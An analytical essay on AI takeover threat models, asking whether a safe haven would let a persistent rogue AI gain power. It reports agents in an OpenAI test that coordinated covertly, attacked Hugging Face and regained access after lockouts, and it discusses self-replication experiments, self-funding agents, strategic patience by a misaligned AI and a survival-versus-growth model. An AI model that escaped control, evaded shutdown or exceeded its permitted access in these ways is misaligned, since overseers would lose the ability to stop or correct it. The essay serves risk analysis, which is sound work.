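# Persistence versus power: whether surviving in a safe haven helps a misaligned AI take over

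## Rogue AI, takeover and the question of the safe haven

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the intent of the people who built and operate it, and that those people can no longer effectively control. Much of the writing on the subject asks how such a system might escape its developer. A narrower question is what happens if it then finds a safe haven, which is a territory or an operator whose authorities cannot or will not stop it from running there. The haven might be a hostile state, a state too weak to enforce its own orders, or a company that earns money from the arrangement. A safe haven would let the AI survive, but it is much less clear whether the haven would also bring the AI closer to a takeover, meaning control over humanity's future that humans cannot reverse.

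### What an AI runs on

Today's general-purpose AI models are very large sets of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's computers run the model on many examples and repeatedly adjust the weights until the outputs become useful. After training, the weights largely determine how the model responds to users. They are stored in files, and each copy works as well as the original and independently of it, so deleting one copy leaves the others intact. Many leading laboratories keep their weights on guarded servers. Other developers publish theirs, so anyone can download and run these open-weight models, and nobody can recall them afterwards.

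A model's weights do nothing by themselves, because running the model takes compute. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned research synthesis, uses that word for chips, software and data centres together. Analysts often count compute in H100s, a common AI chip. Running another copy of an ordinary program costs almost nothing, but each additional copy of a large AI model needs expensive hardware, electricity and cooling. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, an essay on AI policy, treats this running cost as the only limit on self-copying inherent in the technology. Most other limits have to come from people and institutions.

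The concern is with agents, which are systems that connect a model to tools so that it can create files, act on websites, run programs and hand tasks to other agents, with little or no human supervision. A model that only answers questions could not do much outside human control, but an agent can in principle rent a server, pay the bill and write to the hosting company. One set of weights can also drive many agents at once, so "an AI" here may mean a single program or several thousand copies working together, and stopping one copy would not necessarily stop the others.

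All of these copies run on chips in a building. Somebody owns the chips and the building, and a government claims authority over the land. The customer who holds the account, the cloud company or the state could therefore shut down an agent on an ordinary cloud service. Some newer designs loosen this control. *Sovereign Agents* (2026) describes agents that hold their own cryptographic keys, manage digital money and pay for their own computing. They operate on blockchain networks, on sealed parts of processors and on pools of hardware with many separate owners, and they need no single authority's permission to keep running. Such a design divides authority over an agent among many parties but does not remove it, since each machine in the pool still has an owner and an address.

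An advanced AI would need more than machines to survive and operate. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists five kinds of infrastructure it would depend on, which he calls survival dependencies: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production, and the generation and distribution of power. He says an AI would need all five to function at global scale, but that some of them could be enough on their own for it to survive in one locality or region. If that is right, a fairly small territory could keep an AI running but might fall well short of what a worldwide campaign requires.

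### Rogue AI, loss of control and takeover

An AI agent can go rogue without malice or any wish for freedom. Schneier on Security's *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026) compares AI agents to the genies of folklore, who grant wishes literally and ruin the people who made them. For example, someone asks an agent to save money on a phone plan, and the agent cancels the plan. More worrying cases follow the same pattern. In tests in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, gave advanced agents a cybersecurity challenge, and some of them acted against real projects and people outside the exercise. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that the institute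 found unauthorised activity in 10 of 122 runs and no resulting harm. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the proportion is weak evidence about products on sale, but the tests show that agents can take unauthorised actions without being told to.

On 16 October 2026 three American agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published voluntary practices that call events of this type "control incidents". The term covers significant actions by a highly capable agent that breach the limits of its task or of human oversight, without direction from an operator or an adversary. It therefore excludes an AI that attacks a power grid on the orders of a criminal gang, because the gang is using the AI as a weapon and the remedy is to act against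 the gang.

"Rogue" describes what a system is doing and who can stop it, while "misalignment", as Bengio and colleagues use it, is a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with human intentions. A system may never get the chance to act on that propensity. A misaligned model on a well-guarded server, with no tools and no network connection, might stay harmless for as long as it runs.

Loss of control is a stronger condition. Bengio and colleagues define it as a situation in which at least one general-purpose AI system runs "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher treats these two possibilities as separate classes. If regaining control is extremely costly, governments need plans for containing the system and then removing it, which in the worst cases include shutting down networks or electricity supplies on which people's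 lives depend. If it is impossible, only prevention is useful. He also separates adversarial cases, in which an AI works against human control, from accidental ones, in which people depend on AI systems too heavily to switch them off, or many systems interact too fast for anyone to intervene. The safe haven question concerns adversarial cases.

Because the definition uses the word "anyone", some havens would not involve a loss of control. An AI might escape its developer but run on the machines of a host government that can switch it off at any time. Neither the developer nor its government would control the AI, but the host would, so the definition would be met only if the host lost control too.

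Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. Some of those whom Bengio and colleagues cite consider even human extinction plausible. Others think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The disagreement is about three conditions that would all have to hold: the AI has the capabilities to undermine human control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and its environment gives it the access and opportunity to do so. A haven first affects the third condition, because arriving in one changes an AI's surroundings but does not immediately change its capabilities or propensities.

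Takeover differs in kind from both rogue AI and loss of control. It requires an AI, or a group of them, to gain a hold over humanity's future that humans cannot undo, whereas loss of control concerns what humans can still do to the AI. An AI can therefore be rogue and out of control without having taken over. Suppose that an agent copies its weights to rented servers in several countries and pays the rent by doing small programming jobs online. Its developer never wanted this and cannot stop it, so the agent is rogue. When one provider closes an account, the copies elsewhere keep running, and the authorities could stop them all only by disconnecting networks that hospitals and banks rely on. Regaining control has become extremely costly, which meets the definition of loss of control. But nothing resembling a takeover has occurred, because elected governments still govern, armies still take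 their orders from people, and the agent earns only enough to pay for a few racks of chips.

The example is hypothetical. In the best-known real case, the July 2026 intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face, the rogue agents never left OpenAI's own machines. Hyperdimensional nevertheless predicts that self-supporting agents will come, and probably soon. It expects some to support themselves through crime and others through lawful work, and says people will have to find ways of living alongside them. It accepts that a genuine loss of control could follow if nobody builds suitable institutions, but does not consider human extinction likely. Gruetzemacher is more pessimistic. He accepts that even scenarios in which regaining control is impossible need not end in extinction or catastrophe, but thinks they would probably lock in a worse future indefinitely. Both accounts agree that a takeover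 means humans have lost control, but that humans can lose control without a takeover.

### Why the place matters

A government that discovers a rogue AI on servers within its borders can order the operator to shut it down. The operator will normally comply, because the state can fine the company, seize the machines or arrest the managers. The same order to an operator abroad takes effect only if the other government chooses to enforce it, and that government may be unwilling, lack the means, or doubt the claim that the AI is rogue. Gruetzemacher observes that a response to an AI entrenched across the world will require either coordination among states or unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty. But he leaves geopolitics outside the scope of his framework, so he doesn't address what to do about a government that refuses.

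Ordinary AI regulation already faces a milder form of the problem. Companies build systems in one jurisdiction and deploy them in others, and the harm may occur in a third. Bengio and colleagues point to firms that relocate to escape stricter rules and to countries' uneven capacity for governance. They add that these gaps are hard to close because international coordination takes long negotiation and limits states' freedom to set their own rules, which states value. They are discussing companies here, but the same differences in rules could also help a rogue AI or the people who shelter it.

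Even a willing government may be late to put defences in place, such as monitoring of data centres, AI tools that find and repair security holes, and officials who can recognise a rogue agent. The expertise behind these defences is concentrated in a few places. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a count in which developers in the United States and China produced nearly nine in ten of the notable AI models of 2024. In some countries more than half of the population uses AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share probably remains below a tenth. This gap suggests that countries start from very uneven positions, though public use is a crude proxy for the state of a country's defences, and a country with little AI may also have few machines on which a rogue system could run.

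Dependence on foreign suppliers adds to the delay. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a Stanford analysis of national strategies, expects many countries to combine assured access to foreign models and hardware with domestic capacity, in case that access fails. Their domestic efforts tend to focus on cheaper models for local languages and underserved markets. A government in this position may receive the best defensive tools months after the states that make them, or not at all. The American practices of October 2026 do not solve this problem, because they are voluntary, mainly address the training and testing of advanced agents, and impose nothing on the owner of a data centre in a third country.

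### The dispute

A rogue AI's survival alone does not always alarm the people who plan for these events. In Gruetzemacher's scheme, the AI may still exist during containment, provided that it cannot operate freely. Responders must then remove the threat before they lift their measures, or the situation will return to its earlier state. A safe haven would interrupt this sequence, because responders could perhaps contain the AI but could not reach it to remove it, and they could hardly keep emergency measures in force forever.

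Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considered a similar prospect in a November 2026 report on sovereign agents, which are AI agents that obtain their own compute, copy themselves across networks and resist shutdown. According to Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control ar putea să nu fie*, a Romanian news report on the study, he described a possible future in which such agents become permanent actors in society, able to attack critical infrastructure or train successive generations of more capable agents. An AI that survives could attack infrastructure with the skills it already has, but training a more capable successor would mean that it had used its survival to gain power. Opinions differ on this second possibility.

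On one view, a haven helps a misaligned AI survive but does little to help it take over. The AI keeps running at the margin of the world economy, on whatever hardware its host owns or can obtain. Meanwhile, laboratories elsewhere build stronger systems with far more compute, and defenders use those systems. Other states can restrict the haven's trade, network connections and chip supply, and the host may decide to stop sheltering the AI. An AI that was too weak to take over when it escaped therefore grows weaker relative to its opponents every year. It remains a nuisance and perhaps a serious criminal threat, but does not become capable of taking over.

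On the opposing view, the strength an AI needs for a takeover, its takeover threshold, depends on its circumstances. An AI that escapes with nothing and is pursued immediately must succeed quickly and by skill alone, which perhaps only an extraordinarily capable system could do. A less capable system could proceed slowly if it were protected. It could earn money, buy compute, run more copies of itself, work on improving itself, and win over people with the legal standing and physical access it lacks, including members of the host government. Each of these gains would make up for some missing ability. On this view, a system far too weak to take over when it escaped might manage it later from a haven.

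The first view therefore relies on isolation and the risk of being cut off, and the second on resources, time and recruits. Time is the least settled of these, because while a sheltered AI accumulates money and allies, its opponents build better models and defences. Both sides can accept that an AI in a haven could do a great deal of damage, but they disagree about whether its means would grow faster than those of the people trying to contain it.

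## What it means for an AI to persist outside human control

An AI persists if it keeps running, or can resume, despite attempts to shut it down. An AI that stops for a week and then starts again has persisted. Running for a year on a server that nobody tried to switch off does not show whether an AI is persistent. Persistence also depends on who is trying to shut the AI down, so the same agent might outlast a hosting company's efforts to remove it but not a government's.

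### Copies, stored files and income

Persistence is different from replication, which means making more working copies. Replication helps an AI survive only when a single shutdown cannot reach all the copies. If a thousand copies run in one data centre, they all stop when the owner cuts the power. An AI can also persist without replicating, since a single copy might run for years on a friendly government's machines.

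A dormant AI exists only as a file, so it has persisted only if some person or program will start it again. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can start it at any time, but they get the model as its developer published it, without the memory, accounts or money of any agent that once ran on it. If the worry is that an AI will build up resources over time, the loss of those things matters more than the survival of the file.

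*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper on agents whose owners have died, describes a state between running and storage. Its agents operate on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain together. An agent that runs out of funds stops working, but the paper calls it bankrupt rather than dead because anyone can revive it by adding a little money. The agent lasts as long as someone maintains the blockchain, and its revival requires no skill on its part.

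Sovereignty usually means that an agent pays its own way, and some writers use the word mainly for the ability to earn money. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* uses it for a property of the infrastructure, where nobody, including the person who launched the agent, can take its keys or sign on its behalf. An agent that is sovereign in the earning sense can still be easy to stop, for instance if it has plenty of money but runs on one company's server. An agent can also persist without being sovereign in this sense if somebody else pays its bills, which might well be the case for an AI in a safe haven.

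Small experiments with self-funding agents already exist. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes Spore.fun, a system launched in 2024 whose agents hold their own wallets, issue digital tokens to pay their running costs, and breed successor agents. Some survived under real market pressure and others died out.

### Four traits of a self-sovereign agent

The fullest definition comes from Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a paper whose four authors include the computer scientist Dawn Song. They give such an agent four traits:

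- Operational independence: it carries out tasks without human oversight in real time.
- Resource autonomy: it obtains and spends enough money or compute to keep going without a fixed human sponsor.
- Persistence: it can move, copy or restart itself across different infrastructures, so that no single actor can easily shut it down alone.
- Adaptive capability: it changes its behaviour, strategies or tools as conditions change.

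Their definition of persistence is narrower than the one above because it requires the agent to spread. An AI confined to one host's protected machines would not qualify, even if no outsider could interfere with it.

Qu and colleagues arrange the traits into four levels. An agent at the lowest level is an ordinary tool, which stops when its sponsor ends the program or withdraws its access. It reaches the second level when it breaks even, which they write as E[R] ≥ C. E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, and C is its total cost for running the model, outside tools, cloud servers, payment fees and failed attempts. An agent at this level still depends on one host, which can stop it by closing its account, however much money it has.

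At the third level, the agent can start new copies of itself faster than defenders take old ones down, so the lineage of copies can survive the loss of any particular copy. Suppose a lineage has 100 copies and starts 12 new ones a day. It grows if defenders remove 10 a day, but is gone in about a month if they remove 15. Average rates can mislead, though, because copies of one model share the same weaknesses, and a single countermeasure might remove most of them in an afternoon. The fourth level therefore adds the ability to change tactics when platforms respond.

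The takedown rate in this condition depends on humans, so a haven can lower it even if the AI stays the same. If the host refuses to remove copies and outsiders cannot reach them, the rate falls close to zero, and even an AI that rarely or never replicates can meet the condition.

Qu and colleagues believe that the components of a fully self-sovereign agent already exist, but they acknowledge little evidence of agents supporting themselves over long periods. They cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test in which the best agents succeeded on about 2.5 per cent of complete freelance projects, though newer models will have improved on this. They also cite a builder's claim that his agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Running a cheap model at the $1 an hour they quote costs $168 a week, so an agent that earned $200 would barely cover this cost. They also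 warn that small errors build up over long tasks and that an agent that rewrites its own methods can spoil what used to work, but these obstacles are harder to measure.

They respond to doubts about income by arguing that an agent could survive by being profitable only in a narrow line of work, or only now and then. This makes survival considerably easier for an agent that can lie dormant between jobs. They respond to the objection that cloud companies and governments will stop such agents by arguing that central control affects how common the agents are, not whether they exist. That is a fair reply about survival, but in making it they concede a good deal about power, since a few agents in hiding are much less able to take over than a large number operating freely. They add that rare systems can still matter, and point to early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Those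 did lasting damage, but none came close to governing anything.

Ben Hayum's report for the Center for a New American Security draws the boundary differently, defining a sovereign agent as one that supports itself, replicates and persists. Euronews' *'Sovereign AI agents' could evade every kill switch and threaten national security* (2026) summarises the report's concern as agents that never stop, as opposed to agents that go rogue on a task. Read strictly, Hayum's definition would exclude a sheltered AI whose host supplies all its machines, even though such an AI might be the hardest for outsiders to stop.

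### The Hugging Face incident as a test

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face shows that an AI system can have some of these properties without others. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's first account, attributed the whole intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. Four days later, OpenAI found evidence that the agents were its own.

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of data as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and OpenAI had not intended them to communicate with one another. Many of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents later discussed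 among themselves came from that group.

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' records on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI was testing with some safeguards turned off.

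The records behind these figures were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators warn that these agents made errors and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attackers were. Their investigation stopped at 13 July, so OpenAI is the only source for the following week.

The agents resumed their activity after each of two lockouts. By 4 July they had overloaded a shared internal service they were using to communicate. The next day, OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service, which also erased their message board. By 8 July agents had a new board and were back on the internet. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, after they ran code on dozens of its servers. From then until 19 July, OpenAI says, agents turned to the company's own internal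 systems and eventually gained full administrator access to a research cluster.

OpenAI supplied an essential part of this apparent persistence by restarting its cybersecurity tests on 7 July and launching the new agents itself. METR also found that a large share of the agents, including every central coordinator of the attack that it had identified, stopped at about the same time early on 12 July. The investigators do not know why. Activity against Hugging Face then dropped considerably.

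The agents' shared work lasted longer than the agents did. The agent that founded the second message board passed its research to a successor, which went on to direct hundreds of others. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 19 July agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Nobody had copied any weights. The earlier agents' notes and stolen credentials were still there, and became useful again once OpenAI supplied new agents that could read them. Definitions of persistence based only on copies and income would leave out this kind of continuity.

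Of the four traits, the agents had a good deal of operational independence, since they divided up work, built tools and took instructions from one another without human direction. They were also adaptable, finding new routes when OpenAI closed the old ones. They had no resource autonomy, because the models ran on OpenAI's compute throughout. Hyperdimensional points out that the agents did not copy their weights or look for replacement compute, as agents trying to survive a shutdown would have had reason to do, and concludes that they were rogue but not sovereign. They ran code on outside machines, including in a compromised application that a customer had placed on the cloud service Modal, but that code supported the attack and did not run the models.

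The incident is weaker evidence about resistance to shutdown, because for weeks nobody ordered one. On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. The alert that led to the shutdown came on 19 July. Over the next day OpenAI stopped the active runs, blocked the test from starting again, disabled 311 repositories that had carried messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models and locked away the weights, but it then found one more version and shut it down on 29 July. The shutdown took ten days from the alert, even though OpenAI owned the machines and needed no one's permission. Removing a similar group of agents from rented machines in several countries would probably take longer, if the owners agreed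 to help at all.

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one. OpenAI also uses the phrase "warning shot". The incident is a serious warning about agents that defeat technical barriers and recruit one another. It is much less informative about whether an AI can keep itself running, since the agents never had to find a machine to run on.

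### Whether motive matters

A common objection is that these agents were only following OpenAI's instructions. Fortune (2026) made this case in July, reporting OpenAI's statement that the models had no malicious intent and were trying to solve the evaluation. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's technical review said the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved rather cautiously. On this view, an agent that cheats on a test is a poor model for an AI that wants to escape human control.

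The later investigations support part of the objection. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents believed the scorer would check their methods as well as their answers, but OpenAI's version did not check methods, and the intrusion did not improve their scores. They also did not seem attached to their own survival. Some volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own runs because the results would help the others, which an agent with a strong drive to keep running would not obviously do.

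But by the time of the attack, the agents had gone beyond their assigned tasks. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside the scope of their work. They joined because they thought the research would be broadly useful and were inclined to help their peers. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the board joined in quickly. OpenAI describes agents that stopped working on their own tasks and sought credentials and access for the group. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

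The stronger reply to the objection is that an agent's motive makes little difference to the people who have to stop it. They must find the same processes, revoke the same credentials and check the same machines whether the agent wants freedom or a high score. An agent also doesn't have to be rebelling to try to survive. Hyperdimensional argues that an agent with any long-term objective may protect its compute, money and copies because losing them would get in the way. Qu and colleagues go further and assume, for their analysis, that the developer sets the agent's goal and the agent never rewrites it. The developer might assign it to earn revenue, or just to keep operating.

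Motive affects whether an agent tries to survive and how long it keeps trying. OpenAI trained the research model to be highly persistent, meaning reluctant to give up on a task. This is different from resisting shutdown, since such an agent could still stop willingly once it had its answer. Circumstances also change behaviour a great deal. When OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT product, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. An AI may therefore have the skills to persist but never use them.

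### Experiments in self-copying

No model copied itself in the incident, but researchers had already tested whether models could do so. In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They connected two open-weight models to software that let them run commands on a computer, told them to copy themselves, and counted a trial as a success only if it produced a separate, working copy. Meta's Llama model, with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), succeeded in half of its trials, and Alibaba's Qwen, with 72 billion, succeeded in nine out of ten.

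In March 2025 the same group extended the work to 32 AI systems, and 11 of them copied themselves. One of them had only 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer. The group also reported that more capable models generally did better. All of these models are old and weak by current standards, so copying is no longer much of an obstacle for a model that can access its own weights.

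However, the experimenters had removed most of the difficulties a fugitive AI would face. They supplied the weights, a computer able to run them and the software through which the model issued commands. The models did not have to take their weights from a guarded server, pay for a second machine or keep a customer satisfied. Nobody was looking for the copies, and each trial ended when a copy worked. Starting a copy takes brief, competent system administration. The Fudan trials did not test whether a model could keep a lineage going for six months, which also takes money every week, repairs when something breaks and a response to each countermeasure.

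The Hugging Face agents were in almost the opposite situation. They worked for days on a large, changing project against real security systems, but did not need to reproduce or earn money. Current models may already be able to survive in the wild, but inferring this from the two results assumes that abilities seen separately, under different conditions and in different models, will work together reliably for months in one system. Qu and colleagues identify long-run reliability as one weakness.

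In early 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* said that AI systems still lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, though they were improving at autonomous operation. By late August OpenAI was saying that current capabilities made loss-of-control incidents possible. The July events do not quite refute the report's judgement, because its definition requires that regaining control be extremely costly, and OpenAI regained control within days of noticing. But they do weaken the reassuring view that the agents could not sustain a complicated project. The better reasons to doubt that an AI could survive alone are now that it might not earn enough income, stay reliable for months or try to survive at all.

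### How much ability persistence needs

An AI with a tolerant host seems to need very few capabilities of its own to persist. The host can provide the building, machines, electricity and staff who restart the system when it fails. A modest open-weight model could last for years this way, as long as the host can keep getting supplies. The AI only has to remain useful to its host, or at least cheap enough to ignore. It would persist despite opposition from anyone except the host. To survive if the host changed its mind, it would need many of the abilities of an AI with no host.

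Surviving without a host is much harder. The AI must pay for its compute, replace lost copies and adapt to its opponents for months without a serious mistake. The evidence from 2026 suggests that frontier models already have much of the technical skill, but it does not establish that any of them can earn a steady income or stay reliable for that long. Current systems seem able, or nearly able, to survive briefly outside human control, but none has been shown to survive a determined search for long.

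How hard people search for the AI will depend partly on what it does. A few inconspicuous copies that do small jobs may not be worth an international effort to remove. If the AI steals on a large scale, buys large amounts of compute or attacks infrastructure, governments and companies have a reason to cooperate, and the takedown rate rises. The steps that would bring an AI power therefore also make it harder for the AI to survive without a host. If a host keeps protecting it, those steps could threaten its survival less.

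## How survival could lower the capability needed for takeover

An AI in a safe haven can take steps that would get it removed elsewhere, such as buying large amounts of compute. Whether those steps could lead to a takeover depends on how much power they give the AI and how much a takeover requires.

### Power and the takeover threshold

Power is the ability to get one's way against opposition. Some of it comes from skill, for example at finding security holes or planning a long campaign. The rest comes from resources, allies and position, such as money, people who will sign a lease, or control over a system that others depend on. A mediocre AI that runs a national electricity grid may well be more powerful than a brilliant AI that has little beyond its skill and one rented server.

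The takeover threshold is the strength an AI needs to overcome the defenders it faces at a given time, so it rises as defenders get stronger. Suppose an AI can break into most company networks in the year it escapes, and its skill never changes. Over the next two years, defenders use newer models to find and repair the holes it relies on. The AI can then get into far fewer networks, and would have needed to improve considerably to remain as dangerous as it was.

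New AI systems could raise the capability a rogue AI needs to take over if they are loyal to the defenders, or lower it if they are not. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, discusses both cases in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025. He thinks several responsible companies could have their AIs detect and counter rogue ones, and that the side with 90 per cent of the resources has usually won in the past. But if almost all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons, he expects humans would be in serious trouble.

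Defenders can also raise the threshold by making important systems harder to seize. Gruetzemacher suggests robots that stop working unless hardware under human control keeps renewing their authorisation, and power stations with physical shutdown switches that no cyberattack can bypass. He argues that enough such measures could keep an AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. But he admits that many of them would have limited effect unless countries everywhere adopted them, and a government that shelters a rogue AI is unlikely to install them.

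### Three ways to lower the bar

The claim that a haven "lowers the bar" for takeover could mean that an AI needs less capability to succeed. Suppose the host has nuclear weapons and sides with the AI. The defenders have lost a member, and those who remain may hesitate to use force. The AI then needs less strength to win than it would against a united and confident opposition.

The claim that a haven lowers the capability needed for takeover could also mean that the AI can start weaker because it grows after it arrives. The host supplies data centres, customers and staff that the AI lacked when it escaped, so its initial strength matters less. The defenders are as strong as before and the AI must still match them in the end, so the haven lowers only the capability needed at the start. People who make the claim often seem to mean this.

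On a more modest reading, the host refuses to enforce foreign shutdown orders but gives the AI no machines or money. The level of capability needed for takeover stays the same and the AI gains capability no faster, but it is more likely to survive long enough to reach that level.

A single haven can help an AI in some ways and hinder it in others. A remote and secretive host might protect an AI well but leave it with few chips and a poor network connection, so that it survives longer but grows more slowly. A powerful host that openly takes the AI's side might frighten other governments into rushing to build defences, which would raise the capability needed for takeover. Showing that an AI would be safer in a haven is therefore not enough to show that the haven would make takeover easier.

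### The premises of the argument for power

The argument that a haven could turn a weak rogue AI into a takeover threat has four premises:

1. The AI survives in the haven.
2. It gains strength faster than its defenders do.
3. Its opponents do not cut it off before it is strong enough.
4. It can use its strength beyond the haven.

An AI can survive in isolation, running for years after its opponents have stopped its supply of chips and blocked its bank transfers. Ben Hayum's report on sovereign agents imagines that they might train ever more capable successors, but a sheltered AI that did so every year would still fall behind if laboratories elsewhere improved faster. According to Digi24, the report also urges the United States to prepare for prevention to fail and to limit what such agents could then do, which would be a policy of denying power to agents that have already achieved persistence.

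The fourth premise is easy to overlook. An AI might come to control its host country completely, including the courts and the army, and still be unable to compel anyone abroad. It would need some way to exert power there, such as cyberattacks, trade, weapons or allies in other countries. Most of these require connections to the outside world, which opponents can watch or cut. An AI that gives up these connections to protect itself makes the fourth premise harder to satisfy.

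The argument needs all four premises. If each had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about one in four. This is a reason to be cautious about any argument whose steps merely sound plausible, but hardly a reason to dismiss the risk, because the consequences of a takeover would be so serious.

### Karnofsky's "AI headquarters"

Karnofsky made an early case for the value of a safe base in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He imagines AIs that are roughly as capable as people and whose main advantage is their number. He uses an estimate that training the first such system would take 10^30 calculations and that running one copy would take 10^14 per second. The computers that trained it could then provide 10^16 seconds of running time, enough to run about 300 million copies for a year. That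 is equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, before the AIs have earned any money to buy more hardware. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that they all coordinate to overthrow humanity.

Even a population of AIs this large would be vulnerable if people realised what it was planning, because they could attack or shut down the few areas that hold most of the servers. Karnofsky concludes that the AIs would need one or more "AI headquarters" where they could safely run servers and factories, do research and build military equipment. Human allies might own the property on paper. The AIs might instead use a company's servers and fake the evidence that they were working for it, or make a deal with a government to help defend some territory, which would be a safe haven in the sense used here.

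From then on, he expects the headquarters to grow. The AIs there earn money, buy property and computing power, and recruit more people. They become dangerous enough that governments hesitate to attack them, as governments now hesitate to attack many small countries. They may also leave the scale of the threat unclear. Outsiders would then see an AI that wants autonomy and sometimes behaves badly, but could not tell how large it has become. When the headquarters is strong enough to attack, AIs elsewhere join in. Humans can switch off the ones they catch, but then struggle to get much use out of their own servers and robots.

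This supports the view that protected time can be turned into power, but the AI population it describes is enormous from the start and has help from AIs inside its enemies' systems. A single fugitive AI has neither advantage. Karnofsky also assumes that AIs cooperate against people when he answers the idea that rival AIs would keep one another in check. He says the outcome depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. By that standard, if most AIs outside the haven kept working for people, a lone AI inside it would be badly outmatched.

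He does consider a case that starts with a single AI. If people confined human-level AI to a tiny share of the world's computers, one AI might break into enough servers to make a few copies, recruit a few people and earn the money to grow into a huge population. He describes this situation with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman: "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." This is much closer to the case of a fugitive in a haven. But it assumes that compute is plentiful and that few other AIs compete for it, and the opposite has happened. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, point out that OpenAI recently ran about 10,000 agents at once on one mathematics problem. A fugitive today would have to compete for chips with companies that can use them profitably.

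A base plays a smaller part in Karnofsky's later thinking. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he suggests that an early misaligned AI's ideal starting strategy is to do nothing wrong and be helpful and honest, so that people give it more and more responsibility. If it does misbehave, it might try to interfere with other AIs' training, coordinate with other AIs, or find a "safe space" in which to plan and make deals with them. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objects that the company might replace a patient AI with a newer model that doesn't share its goals. Karnofsky agrees that this could give the AI a deadline. Gruetzemacher also thinks that an AI that expects to be replaced soon may take large risks.

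A haven would remove that deadline, because nobody there has to replace the AI. But the AI would still become obsolete as other models improved, and by fleeing it would lose the trust and access that made waiting attractive. A haven is clearly better for the AI than deletion, but it may be a worse route to power than another two years of good behaviour inside a leading laboratory.

### A model of growth and removal

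A simple model of survival and growth treats an AI's strength as one quantity that combines skill, copies, money and allies. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody has observed a rogue AI growing in a haven. The AI's strength grows at a constant rate g, the threshold for takeover grows at rate d, and h is the yearly hazard that someone removes the AI for good. The AI has about a 61 per cent chance of surviving any given year if h is 0.5, and about a 90 per cent chance if h is 0.1.

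Suppose the AI starts with one hundredth of the strength it needs. It reaches the threshold after T = ln(100)/(g − d) years, where ln is the natural logarithm and ln(100) is about 4.6. Its chance of lasting that long is e^(−hT). The table assumes that the threshold doubles every 12 months. The last column gives the fraction of the threshold at which an AI would have to start to have a 50% chance of reaching it.

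| Situation | AI's strength doubles every | Hazard h | Years to threshold | Chance of surviving until then | Start needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No haven | 6 months | 0.5 | 6.6 | 3.6% | 38% |
| Haven, growth unaffected | 6 months | 0.1 | 6.6 | 51% | 0.8% |
| Haven, some isolation | 9 months | 0.1 | 20 | 14% | 20% |
| Haven, severe isolation | 11 months | 0.1 | 73 | under 0.1% | 65% |

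If protection doesn't slow the AI down, it raises the chance of reaching the threshold from 3.6 to 51 per cent and lowers the starting strength needed for an even chance from more than a third of the threshold to less than a hundredth. A haven could then bring a weak AI within reach of takeover. But the benefit disappears quickly if isolation slows the AI down. The AI is still better off in the haven at a doubling time of 9 months, but would do better outside it at 11 months.

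This is because the two formulas combine into one, (1/100)^(h/(g − d)), so the AI's chance depends on the hazard divided by its lead in growth rate. The haven in this example cuts the hazard to a fifth, so it helps only if the AI keeps more than a fifth of that lead. It breaks even if it slows the doubling time of the AI's strength from 6 months to 10.

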